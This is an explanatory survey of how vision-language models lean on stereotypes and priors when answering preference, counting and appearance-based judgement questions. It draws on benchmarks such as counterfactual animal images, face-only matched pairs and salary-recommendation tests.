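# Stereotype shortcuts in vision-language models' answers about preferences and judgements

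## Preference questions, shortcuts and stereotypes

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also use the names multimodal large language model (MLLM) and large vision-language model (LVLM), which Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models*, treat as synonyms. People ask VLMs to read documents and describe photographs, but also to give advice suited to a particular person, such as where to go on holiday or which of two prints a friend would rather hang on the wall. The answer to such a question can't be read directly from an image, so the model has to infer something about the person. It can do this from evidence about that person or from a guess about people of the same kind.

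### From picture to answer

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A fusion stage translates those numbers into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text together and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It outputs one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. When a question has fixed options, researchers can compare the options' probabilities directly. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) averaged the log-probability over each option's tokens to avoid penalizing longer answers.

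This procedure does not show what an answer is based on. A probability of 0.7 for "beach" could come from the palm trees in a photo or from the user's age in the text. Models can also miss relevant details in the image. Wu and colleagues point out that taste in fashion, home decor or art often depends on colour, texture and context, which language captures poorly and models may fail to extract.

A preference question asks what a particular person or group would like or choose. For example, a user might share an album of holiday photos and ask whether a mountain trek or a week at the beach would suit her better. The benchmark *MMPB* (2025) builds such questions from an image and a written description of a person's likes and dislikes. Some ask whether the image is related to what that person enjoys.

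A judgement question asks for an evaluation, such as how pleasant an image is or how competent a pictured person seems. Someone selling a flat might ask a VLM to rate a photo of the living room from one to ten. Facts about the user can change the answer, even though the question doesn't seem to involve the user. In a task from *AesBiasBench* (2025), stating a gender moved the answers of one model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, slightly closer to male annotators' pooled preferences (by 0.0074 on a similarity score) and slightly further from female annotators' (by 0.0021). These shifts are tiny, but they show that a model's answer to a general question about how something looks can move toward men's preferences without anyone asking for a man's view.

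For either kind of question, a VLM has four things to draw on:

- The image, including any photos the user has supplied.
- The wording of the question and its options. "A gruelling trek" and "a relaxing beach" tilt the answer before anyone opens the album, and researchers check for this with blind tests, which leave the image out.
- What it knows of the user. A user attribute is a fact about the user, stated or inferred, such as age, gender, race or a listed taste. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, also count documents the user has written and records of past interactions as usable data.
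- What is popular in general. If most people like beaches, "beach" is a fair bet for a stranger.

### Shortcuts

The idea that a model can give right answers for the wrong reason is older than VLMs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of it, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In questions about preferences and judgements, a shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer often enough for a model to score well without doing the reasoning the question is meant to test.

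Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers break the link between shape and position, its accuracy falls to chance because it had learned position rather than shape. It could have fitted the training data by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so finding out which one the network learned requires pictures on which the rules give different answers.

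Shortcuts also appeared outside toy examples. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed cows on a beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. A hiring tool at Amazon favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the usual training objective, which does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple predictor. They add that larger datasets rarely remove the shortcuts.

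A model can use a stereotype as a shortcut on a preference benchmark. Suppose the benchmark covers 100 users in their sixties, of whom 70 prefer the beach. A model that ignores the photos and always answers "beach" because of the users' age scores 70 per cent. On a leaderboard, that may pass for a modest understanding of people. Scoring the two groups separately would show that the model is right about all 70 users who prefer the beach and wrong about the other 30.

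### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how the model should have used the photos. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence in a particular case. If 30 per cent of the user's age group prefer a mountain trek to a beach, the prior probability that the user prefers a trek is 0.30, and the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

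Now the album comes in. It is full of ridgelines and muddy boots, and an album like that is seven times likelier to come from someone who prefers treks than from someone who prefers beaches. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

0.30/0.70 × 7 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a chance of 0.75, so the answer should be "trek".

Counting people gives the same result. Suppose the group has 1,000 people, of whom 300 prefer treks and 700 prefer beaches. If 35 per cent of the trekkers and 5 per cent of the beachgoers have such an album, that is 105 trekkers and 35 beachgoers, so three in four of these 140 people prefer treks. A model that uses only the prior would answer "beach" for all 140 and be wrong about 105 of them.

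Four open-weight VLMs tested by Barua and colleagues blended their prior with the evidence rather than choosing between them, though the weights they gave their sources could be off. The researchers gave the models 2,765 questions for which a text passage and an image supported different answers, such as a description of a grey sky beside a photo of a blue one. They blurred the images and scrambled the passages to varying degrees, then tried to predict the models' answers by adding the prior, the text evidence times one weight and the image evidence times another, all expressed as log odds. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and tested them on cases with both degraded. The sum explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three of the models and 69 per cent in the fourth. A rule that followed the source with the higher confidence did clearly worse.

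Such a weight can be applied to the trek example, where in logarithms the prior counts −0.85 and the photos +1.95, which sum to 1.10, the logarithm of 3. If the model gives the photos less than about 44 per cent of their proper weight, the total stays below zero and it still answers "beach", so it can get this wrong even when it takes some account of the photos. Extending the result from grey skies to holiday tastes is an inference, however, because the study's questions were factual and it did not vary the prior independently of the evidence.

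Work on text-only models suggests that smaller ones, at least, do not automatically learn about a person from their choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of three flights to a user whose earlier choices revealed what she cared about. Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. After training on that assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84 per cent of the time. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that smaller models adjust too little to what they observe. Larger models get better at inferring a user's type from a series of ratings but remain below the Bayesian reference.

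### Base rate, displaced evidence, false stereotype

"Beach" can be the wrong answer for this user in three ways, only two of which involve a mistake by the model.

If the model has no album and knows only the user's age, and 70 per cent of that age group prefer the beach, "beach" is the best single guess, though it will be wrong for three users in ten. The model is using an accurate base rate because it has no better information. Zhang and colleagues describe this practice as persona-level personalization, which sorts users into groups and suits those about whom a system has little data. It counts as stereotyping only under a broad definition. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that the philosopher Erin Beeghly adopts such a definition, under which to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership", whether or not any harm follows.

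Even a sound base rate can pull predictions about individuals too close to the middle of their group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey had answered 55 questions. Adding a demographic profile raised the average correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8 per cent of respondents, the model's answers with the profile were nearer to the middle of the demographic group than the person's own answers were, compared with about 50 per cent when the researchers replaced the model with another real member of the group. The researchers call this stereotyping. However, the profile contained only demographic information, and a careful statistician would also have guessed near the middle, so GPT-5.1's result looks more like an effect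 of limited information than a misuse of it. The same explanation doesn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, because adding the profile made its predictions worse (the correlation fell from 0.599 to 0.550) and still moved them towards the group's middle for 69.4 per cent of people.

If the model still answers "beach" when the album is put back, the base rate has displaced better evidence. The 0.30 was correct, but the model didn't multiply it by seven, or multiplied it by much less. The pneumonia detector failed in the same way, using the hospital's true rate of pneumonia instead of reading the lungs.

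A false stereotype is an error in the model's prior. Suppose half of the age group prefers treks, but the model's prior is still 0.30. With strong photos, the model still answers correctly, although it puts the chance of a trek preference at 0.75 when the correct figure is 0.875. With weaker photos, which are only twice as likely to come from a trekker, the correct chance is 0.67 but the model estimates 0.46. It therefore answers "beach", even though it weighed the photos correctly.

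Such priors often start from a real difference between groups. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) explain this using the ratio of a type's share in one group to its share in a comparison group. Types with a high ratio come to mind first, and people overestimate how common they are. Florida has proportionally more residents over 65 than the rest of the United States, so "Floridians are elderly" feels right, although only about 17 per cent of Floridians are over 65. This is a theory of human memory, but VLMs could learn the same distortion from the text and captions that people write.

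Models can exaggerate differences even between groups that hardly differ. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and collected the words that came to mind. From those words, a classifier could tell which of two social groups a person belonged to 46 to 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. When people predicted how each group would respond, the classifier's accuracy was 57 to 79 per cent, so humans exaggerate too. For predictions by GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, accuracy was 71 to 99.9 per cent, and the differences the model described did not match those between the real groups.

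The model says "beach" in all three cases, so its answer alone can't distinguish them. Economists who study discrimination have the same difficulty. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) found that fewer than 7 per cent of the papers they reviewed allowed for mistaken beliefs, and showed that ignoring this possibility leads researchers to mistake error for animus. Two of their remedies can also be applied to VLMs. One is to vary the information, by swapping the album and checking whether the answer changes. The other is to elicit the belief, by asking the model for the group's preference without any photos and comparing its answer with a survey of real people.

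Asking the model for its reasons is less useful. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) examined the explanations VLMs gave when they judged a pictured person's occupation. Most explanations cited generic cues such as a "professional demeanor", and the authors suspect that they often justify a choice after the fact, when cues the model didn't mention had already shaped it.

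Using a base rate in place of better evidence harms individuals who differ from their group, including those who have shown that they do. A false stereotype misdescribes even the group's typical members. One poor holiday tip matters little, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes the view that many acts can together harm a disadvantaged group even if each contributes almost nothing. The entry also notes that using a trait can be discriminatory even when the trait is relevant to someone's goal. An accurate base rate therefore does not settle what is fair, and people dispute when personalization becomes bias. The errors also affect some groups more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the judgements of 23 open-weight language models with those of real annotators on three subjective tasks. Telling a model the annotator's demographics moved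 its judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, whom such prompts are often meant to serve.

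## When expectation overrides what the image shows

Holiday photos can only make one preference more likely than another, so a model's answer about the user's taste is hard to mark right or wrong. "How many legs does this animal have?" is easier to mark because anyone can count the legs. VLMs still get such questions wrong when the picture shows something unusual. These errors show the influence of a prior in its simplest form, because the questions don't involve a user or anyone's taste.

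A model asked to count the legs in a photo of a three-legged chicken recognises the chicken from its overall shape and surroundings, and recalls that chickens have two legs. It then answers "two", even though the third leg is plainly visible. The same process gives the right answer on an ordinary photo, so ordinary test pictures can't reveal it. A model asked for a celebrity's age could similarly recognise the face and recall a birth date.

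### Altering familiar pictures

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested for this error by changing one detail in pictures of well-known things. They had one model list 100 common animals and an image generator draw each from the side, then add a leg. They kept the 91 animals whose extra leg was clear (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They made similar changes to car and shoe logos (a fourth stripe for Adidas), national flags, chess positions and game boards. They also redrew optical illusions so that the famous answer became wrong, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. Their questions used neutral wording, whereas many earlier tests put the expected answer into the question.

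Five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures, but averaged 17.05 per cent on seven sets of altered ones. The yes/no questions about illusions raise that average, because guessing alone would score 50 per cent on them. On the other six sets, the models averaged about 11 per cent, and they counted the animals' legs correctly only 2.12 per cent of the time.

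VLMs may score low simply because they count badly, rather than because of expectation, so Vo and colleagues recorded how often the models gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version. The models did so 75.70 per cent of the time, whereas plain miscounting would have scattered the errors over many numbers. The pictures were not especially hard for people, since participants who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75 per cent of the time.

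The researchers then removed the backgrounds, so that an animal, for example, appeared without its scene. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14 per cent, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent. The surroundings evidently help trigger the expected answer. But only about half of the drop in expected answers became correct answers. The share of other wrong answers grew from roughly 7 to 27 per cent, so the models also had trouble counting when less in the picture suggested a familiar answer.

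### Scores of newer models

Vo and colleagues also tested two models released in 2025. GPT-5 scored 30.72 per cent and Grok-4 scored 17.71 per cent. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.72 per cent of the time, but counted the animals' legs correctly only 4.76 per cent of the time.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 matched pairs of pictures, which differ in one attribute only. One picture might show a rabbit with two ears and the other the same rabbit with four. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026, had to choose the right count from four options. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covered missing parts, changed logos and inconsistent brain scans as well as counts. Its main prompts drew attention to the usual answer before the question, which makes the test deliberately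 harsh.

| Test | Models | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five models, average | 100% | 17.05% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |

The table shows how much accuracy models lose within each test, but not progress over time, because the tests differ in difficulty. Many changes in *CounterCount* are large, such as a giraffe with five heads, and guessing among four options scores 25 per cent. In the 2026 rows, models lose roughly a third to a half of their accuracy when the picture contradicts what is usual. People's accuracy on *CounterCount* fell from 98.9 to 97.5 per cent.

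On the altered *CounterCount* pictures, 77 per cent of the models' errors were again the usual count. Models seem to overlook a missing part more easily than an extra one. They gave the usual count 64 to 67 per cent of the time when a picture lacked a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22 to 36 per cent of the time when it had extra parts.

### Whether the detail reaches the answer

A model could miss the extra leg because its vision encoder did not detect it, or because later stages did not use that information. To find out which, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers that LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, computed from each picture. The classifier was right 95.26 per cent of the time with the vision encoder's output, and still right 89.08 per cent of the time with the numbers from the language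 model's last layer. The model's own answers were right 49.71 per cent of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

Information that separated the two kinds of picture was therefore available almost to the end, but it may not have been a count of legs. The classifier learned from 5,598 labelled examples and could have used other traces left by the image editor. The VLM was also right only 65.52 per cent of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, so knowledge about animals can't explain all of its difficulty.

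Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture is enough to trigger the expected count. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, the subject became harder to recognise and average accuracy rose by 4.3 points. But words can add to the effect. Accuracy fell by 4.49 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the picture.

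Alzahrani and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next calculation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35.2 per cent more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. This is a correlation, so the researchers then increased the attention to those parts directly, and average accuracy rose by 3.3 points across 14 open models. Attention therefore affects the answer, but it accounts for little of the 42-point gap between unaltered and altered pictures, even though the researchers marked the right region by hand and picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

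### Is the expectation reasonable?

Because three-legged chickens are very rare, a model can be right to answer "two" when a blurred photo seems to show a third leg. Suppose one chicken photo in 10,000 shows a bird with three legs. In a blurred photo, a shape that looks like a third leg might be 100 times more likely to appear if the leg is real. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the leg is real are then about 1 to 100, so "two" is the better answer. In a sharp photo, the evidence might be a million times more likely if the leg is real, which makes the odds about 100 to 1 in favour of "three".

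In the study by Vo and colleagues, participants were right half the time when they saw the altered animals for only 0.2 seconds, and 93.75 per cent of the time when they saw them for two seconds. The models had clear pictures and no time limit. Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what was visible. That warning makes an unusual number of legs much less surprising, yet average accuracy rose only from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent. Reasonable caution about rare events can't explain the errors that remained.

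### Pictures that fit or break a stereotype

Earlier work had already compared expected with unexpected pictures. *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation* (Malik and Johansson, 2023) uses "stereotype" for any heavily skewed expectation, whether about the colour of bananas or the gender of therapists. It pairs each sentence with two pictures, one that fits the expectation and one that breaks it. A model that relies on the picture should change its answer between the two.

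The first set covered 109 objects with a typical colour. The models had to complete sentences such as "The color of this banana is...", once with an image of a yellow banana and once with a green one. LXMERT and FLAVA scored similarly on the typical colours, at 72 and 74 per cent. On the unusual colours, FLAVA scored 69 per cent and LXMERT only 11, mostly because LXMERT repeated the answer it had given for the typical colour. A benchmark with only typical colours would not have shown this difference. In the terms now used for such tests, the yellow banana is a stereotype-consistent item, because the correct answer is the one a stereotype predicts, and the green banana is a stereotype-inconsistent item.

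The second set, which applied the method to people, had 50 sentences about activities, each paired with a photo of a man and a photo of a woman. The models filled in a missing word such as "he" or "she". For activities stereotyped as female, FLAVA chose a male word for 81 per cent of the photos of men and 19 per cent of the photos of women. LXMERT chose one for 95 per cent of the photos of men and 76 per cent of the photos of women. LXMERT's male answers for photos of women can't come from a stereotype about the activity, because the stereotype and the photo both favoured "she", so they reflect a general tendency to choose male words.

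FLAVA showed signs of stereotypes about activities, but only when the image contained no useful information. With a plain black image, it chose a male word for 84 per cent of the male-stereotyped activities and 33 per cent of the female-stereotyped ones. Each group contained only 10 to 21 sentences, so changing one answer moves a score by about 5 to 10 points. Small differences in the results therefore mean little, though the contrast between the two models is too large for this to matter.

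### When the picture does not show gender

A black image is an artificial case, but an ordinary picture can also show a person clearly and leave their gender unclear, as with a worker in full protective gear or a figure seen from behind. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 such images for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the images to four open models that are small by 2026 standards, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

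Three of the models almost always used gender-neutral language when asked to describe what the person was doing. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. All four answered "male" for every firefighter, but also for 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers and 72 to 97 per cent of the babysitters. Makeup artists were the only group that every model labelled mostly "female".

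These answers provide another test of the claim that expectation is useful when a picture is unclear. Here the claim is right in principle, since a model with only a base rate to go on does best to use an accurate one. Official figures put women at 92 per cent of hairdressers in the United States, so always guessing "female" would be right for about 92 in 100 of them. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 12 per cent of the images and "male" for 88. If those guesses had no connection with the hairdressers' real gender, it would be right about 18 per cent of the time:

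0.12 × 0.92 + 0.88 × 0.08 ≈ 0.18

The same default works well for firefighters, 5.1 per cent of whom are women, but it fails for hairdressers because it depends so little on the occupation. In the previous section's terms, the prior itself is wrong. A neutral description would avoid the error, and most of these models gave one when the question allowed it.

### What the models computed before answering

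Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal calculations leaned towards "male" as strongly as their answers did. Each layer of the language model in turn updates the numbers that represent each image patch. At each layer, the researchers compared a patch's numbers with those the model uses for male words such as "father" and female words such as "mother", and counted how many of the 20 nearest words were male and how many were female. A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4 towards female. An image's score is the average of the strongest 5 per cent of its patch scores.

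The measure passed some basic checks. It stayed near zero for scenes without people, and it moved in the expected direction when the researchers added a visible man or woman. Randomly shuffling the "male" and "female" labels on the words removed 98 per cent of the signal.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and then dropped sharply before the output, and the models mostly answered "male". The researchers call this drop suppression. A milder drop also appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Training a model to give careful answers therefore can't be the original source of the pattern.

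The score shows only that an association exists, so the researchers also changed the models' internal numbers and measured how the answers changed. In the middle of Qwen2-VL, they removed the component that separates female from male words. The share of "female" answers fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses and from 60 to 40 per cent for preschool teachers. They also tried adding a component computed from pictures of visible women and men. For three occupations that the model usually called male, "female" answers rose from about 22 to 100 per cent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

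These experiments show that gender information in the middle layers influences the answer. "Suppression" is a fair description of how the measurements change from layer to layer, but the researchers did not identify which parts of the network make the female signal fade later. Each experiment used only 20 or 30 images per occupation, and the score depends on a method of translating image data into the space of words, which may be unreliable in the early layers.

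### Whether reasoning corrects the expectation

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them detect unusual details but doesn't always work. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to reason about a florist of unclear gender, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male".

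In the counting tests, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40 per cent on some questions and then declined. This doesn't prove that long reasoning does harm, because harder questions may lead to longer reasoning. Alzahrani and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They switched it off for their main results, then switched it on for four open models, and average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points.

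Researchers studying social stereotypes have made the same comparison with text-only language models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a word-association test in which a model assigns each word in a list to one of two social groups. The score is the share of words assigned to the stereotyped group in one category, plus the equivalent share in a second category, minus 1. A model that pairs 90 per cent of career words with men and 80 per cent of family words with women would score 0.7, and one that splits both lists evenly would score 0. As the title indicates, reasoning reduced this bias in some cases but not others.

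Calvin Lai's November 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* also studies the reasoning process in language models. Such experiments can show whether reasoning changes how a model associates words with groups. The 3.8-point gain in *CounterCount* is more direct evidence on whether reasoning also leads a VLM to use a detail in a picture.

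## Judging the person in the picture from appearance

Nobody can tell a stranger's competence or salary from a portrait, but people can still ask a VLM for such judgements, for instance when screening job applicants. These questions usually have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers about different people. The comparison is informative only if the pictures don't differ in some other way that could explain the answers.

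### Matched pairs of pictures

Suppose a researcher asks a VLM to estimate salaries from photos of 100 men and 100 women. The model ignores gender and answers $100,000 for anyone in a suit and $60,000 for anyone else. If 80 of the men and 40 of the women wear suits, its average estimate is $92,000 for the men and $76,000 for the women. The researcher would report a $16,000 gender gap, although the difference comes entirely from clothing. Conversely, if more women than men wore suits, a model that gave women lower estimates than men in the same clothes could produce equal averages, which would hide its bias.

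Researchers can use matched pairs of photos to isolate the effect of one attribute, such as the apparent gender of a face. They take one photo and make a second version that changes only that attribute, keeping the scene, pose, clothing and lighting the same. They then ask the model the same question about each version. If its answers differ in a consistent direction over many pairs, the changed attribute is the cause. A single pair is not enough, because answers vary by chance and any one photo may be unusual.

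Even a perfect matched pair shows only that an attribute affects the model's answer. Whether that effect is a mistake depends on what other information the model had.

### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built FOCUS, a set of matched pictures. They chose eight real photos for each of six occupations (chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). An AI image editor then turned each photo into ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, making 480 images in total. They told the editor to change the face but keep the clothes, body, background, expression and apparent age the same.

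The editor mostly followed the instructions. On average, the face changed about six times as much as the rest of the picture. The expression also changed in 12.1 per cent of the images, but excluding those images hardly altered the results of the test most likely to depend on a smile, in which the model chose whom it would rather approach.

Matching changed the results considerably. *VisBias* (2025) asks similar multiple-choice questions about ordinary photos, where the scene varies from person to person. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro both sets and measured how far each group's answers diverged from the answers for everyone, with zero meaning no difference. For salary, the divergence was smaller on the matched pictures for every group, at 2.1 instead of 25.8 for Middle Eastern faces and 4.2 instead of 7.5 for women. For education, it was larger on the matched pictures for three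 of the five racial groups, so uncontrolled scenes may hide differences as well as inflate them. But the two sets also show different people, which could explain part of the contrast.

The image editor might make a face look older or less attractive as it changes the race, and the model might respond to that. Chen and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on 120 pictures from a second editor. They still found differences between groups, but in three of six combinations of model and question, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors in only half of the occupations they could compare. The evidence that disparities exist on these pictures is therefore stronger than the evidence for the direction of any particular one.

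### Three ways to ask

Chen and colleagues used the pictures in REFLECT, a benchmark with three tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the first task, the model sees two versions of the same photo and must choose who probably earns more, who is better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the result only if the model chose the same person both times.

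Models generally picked men as the higher earners and women as the more approachable. On income, they often chose white men and seldom chose Black women. Many results were close to unanimous. The table gives the share of the 45 pairings between groups in which a model chose one group more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Approachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
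| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The second task shows the model one picture and asks for the person's salary bracket or level of education. The gaps between groups were all below 10 per cent. All four models with usable answers gave men higher salary brackets than women, and most non-white groups got lower brackets than white people. The fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, tended to give the same answer whatever the picture. On education, the direction of the gender gap depended on the model.

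The third task is closest to a real decision. The model plays a hiring manager who sees a portrait, an occupation and a short biography, and recommends a salary in dollars. Every portrait appears with each of 50 biographies for its occupation, which gives 24,000 cases. Racial gaps in GPT-5's recommendations stayed below 5 per cent in every occupation. Some models recommended much less for non-white chief executives, but a few extreme answers can produce such gaps. In significance tests that pooled the occupations, race had a clear effect only for Llama, and gender had none for the three models reported. Pooling can hide effects that point in opposite directions, and some effects were clear within single occupations, such as the effect of race on the salaries Gemini recommended for cooks.

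### Why the results depend on the question

Part of the contrast comes from the answer format. Suppose a model would estimate $90,000 for one face and $88,000 for another. If asked who earns more, it would pick the first face every time, so a difference of about 2 per cent would produce a win rate of 100 per cent. REFLECT's salary brackets are mostly $20,000 wide, so both estimates would fall between $80,000 and $100,000 and the difference would disappear. But estimates of $81,000 and $79,000 would fall in neighbouring brackets, and the same $2,000 difference would look like $20,000. A win rate therefore measures how consistent a preference is, but only an answer in dollars shows its size.

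The instructions also differ. The forced-choice prompt included an instruction to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that can accurately predict people's stereotypes should score as highly biased on this test, even if it would never act on them. The salary task has no such instruction, so its smaller gaps are better evidence of what a model would do for an employer.

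The tasks also give the model different evidence. When two versions of a photo differ only in the face, a model that must pick the higher earner can use only race and gender. If men in that occupation earn more on average, choosing the man is a base-rate guess. The third task includes a biography, which is better evidence about the individual. If the salary still changes with the face, then the face has influenced the decision even though the model had information about the person's career.

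The reasons a model gives are again a poor guide to why it chose its answer. When Chen and colleagues had a model add a short explanation to its multiple-choice answers, 57 per cent of the salary explanations and 65 per cent of the education ones cited the context of the photo. The context was the same in all ten versions, so it can't explain why the model's answers differed between them.

### Clothes, age and body type

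*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) varied many visible features besides race and gender. The researchers generated 500 portraits of invented people who differed in age, gender, ethnicity and body type, all facing the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. They then used an image editor to change one feature at a time, such as hairstyle, glasses, make-up, a facial tattoo or clothes. They dropped changes that were too subtle or unclear and tested 34 on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

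The models had to choose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "competent" or "incompetent". Because models can favour the first option or the letter "a", each question appeared in four arrangements that varied the order of the options and their letters. A model that always answered "a" would choose the favourable word in two of the four, so it would score 0.5 for every picture and show no effect of appearance. The researchers ran each arrangement with three random seeds, which fix the chance element in a model's output, giving up to 12 valid answers per question. A picture's score is the share of these answers that were favourable, and the effect of an edit is the edited picture's score minus the original's.

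About 15 of the 34 changes accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total effect. This is a moderate concentration, since it would take 27 changes to reach that share if all had the same effect. Clothes mattered most, followed by facial hair, make-up and glasses. Worn-out clothes typically moved a score by 0.167, and formal business wear moved it by 0.121 in the opposite direction. Messy hair had more than five times the effect of slicked-back hair. Piercings had almost no effect on average, but several piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011.

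Kolli and colleagues point out a flaw in the result for clothes. Showing clothes takes a full-length picture, but the originals show only head and shoulders, so the pictures in each pair differ in framing as well as dress. Framing can't be the whole explanation, because business wear and worn-out clothes both appeared in full-length pictures and had opposite effects. But it may have made clothes look more important than glasses or hair.

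Scores for the original portraits differed most by age and body type. The spread between group averages was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender, so an audit covering only ethnicity and gender would have missed the two largest differences. Elderly and obese people received worse scores. These comparisons are less controlled than matched pairs because they involve different invented people, although the standard pose and background remove much of the usual variation.

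Some of these effects are legitimate. The edits had the largest effect on judgements of whether a person looked stylish (0.244 on average), for which clothes are proper evidence. The next largest effect was on whether the person looked wealthy (0.114), for which clothes are weaker evidence, since rich people can dress badly. Judgements of honesty and loyalty, for which clothes are no evidence, barely changed. Because the size of the effects partly depended on how relevant appearance was to each judgement, the average over all 25 judgements is hard to interpret as a measure of bias.

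### Traits and decisions

A model that thinks badly of a group might be expected to hire fewer of its members. *VIGNETTE*, by Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), tests this by asking several kinds of question about the same groups. Its more than 30 million images each join two computer-generated pictures, for example a man and a woman who are both programming. There are four types of question:

- Factual questions ask what each person is doing, or which of them is doing a given activity.
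- Perception questions ask who is struggling with the activity, who is better at it, who enjoys it and who hates it.
- Stereotype questions show two plain portraits and ask which person is, say, dishonest or capable.
- Decision questions ask whom to choose for a role, such as "Who should I hire as a cook?"

The questions about enjoyment are about a stranger's preferences. If both people are cooking and neither looks happier, the picture contains no evidence about who likes cooking more.

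The three open models in the main test made more factual mistakes about coal miners and Sikhs than about doctors and athletic people. Their answers tended to portray old and disabled people as struggling, and athletic people as coping. The answers also depended on the other person in the picture. Children and adolescents were portrayed as struggling more when they were next to someone older, as were Sikhs, Muslims and Jains when they were next to Christians or Jews.

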